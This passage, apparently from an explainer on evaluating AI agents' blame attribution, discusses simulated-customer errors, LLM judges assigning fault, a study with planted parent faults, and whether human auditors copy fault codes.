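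Simulated customers also make unplanned mistakes. Reviewers in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found that the simulated customer made errors serious enough to prevent success in 4 of 194 conversations. That is only about 2%, but it could matter if the false-blame rate is also just a few per cent.

Other tests use a language model to assign fault. In *J-tau* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol decides whether the agent, the simulated user or the test software caused each failure. The judge in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) marks every error as the agent's or the user's. This is cheaper than labelling by hand, but the results are only as reliable as the judge, which could be checked against planted faults. Unlike the payslip test, these labels also don't show whom the agent blames for a failure, only who caused it.

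The *POIROT* study planted faults, some of them a human's. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic for children, some sessions had a parent who pressed the team to schedule more therapy than the protocol allowed. Among 50 sessions in which the parent was at fault, alone or with others, the agents' votes correctly identified the fault in 31 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, five with GPT-OSS 120B and none with GPT-OSS 20B. The last two models almost never blamed the parent, so they would score very well on a test that counted only false accusations against people, even though the parent was at fault in these sessions.

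### Would a human auditor copy the code?

An official reviewing a file marked "failure to provide information" is in a similar position to Arslan's auditor, because the file contains a conclusion as well as evidence. But Arslan says the study shows nothing about how human organisations behave, so we can't assume that an official would follow a false code as often as Qwen did, or that hiding the code would help as much.

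The trade-off formula does apply to human auditors, because it only averages the effects over two groups of cases, but an agency would have to measure each term for its own staff. Regardless of psychology, an auditor who marks a case "correct" because it was coded that way provides no independent evidence that the code is true. A high rate of agreement could therefore mean only that auditors copy codes.

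The two cases also differ in important ways. A human auditor can phone the claimant. The code often comes from a program that found an empty field, whereas Arslan's agents had read the paperwork. Arslan's full documents also always contained the planted defect, while a lost payslip may have left no record.

An agency could test its auditors on cases whose causes it has already traced. Half of the auditors would see the code and half would not, and the agency would compare the two groups' accuracy separately for true and false codes. If hiding the code makes auditors more accurate when it is false and at most slightly less accurate when it is true, the agency can hide it from each auditor until she has recorded her own finding.
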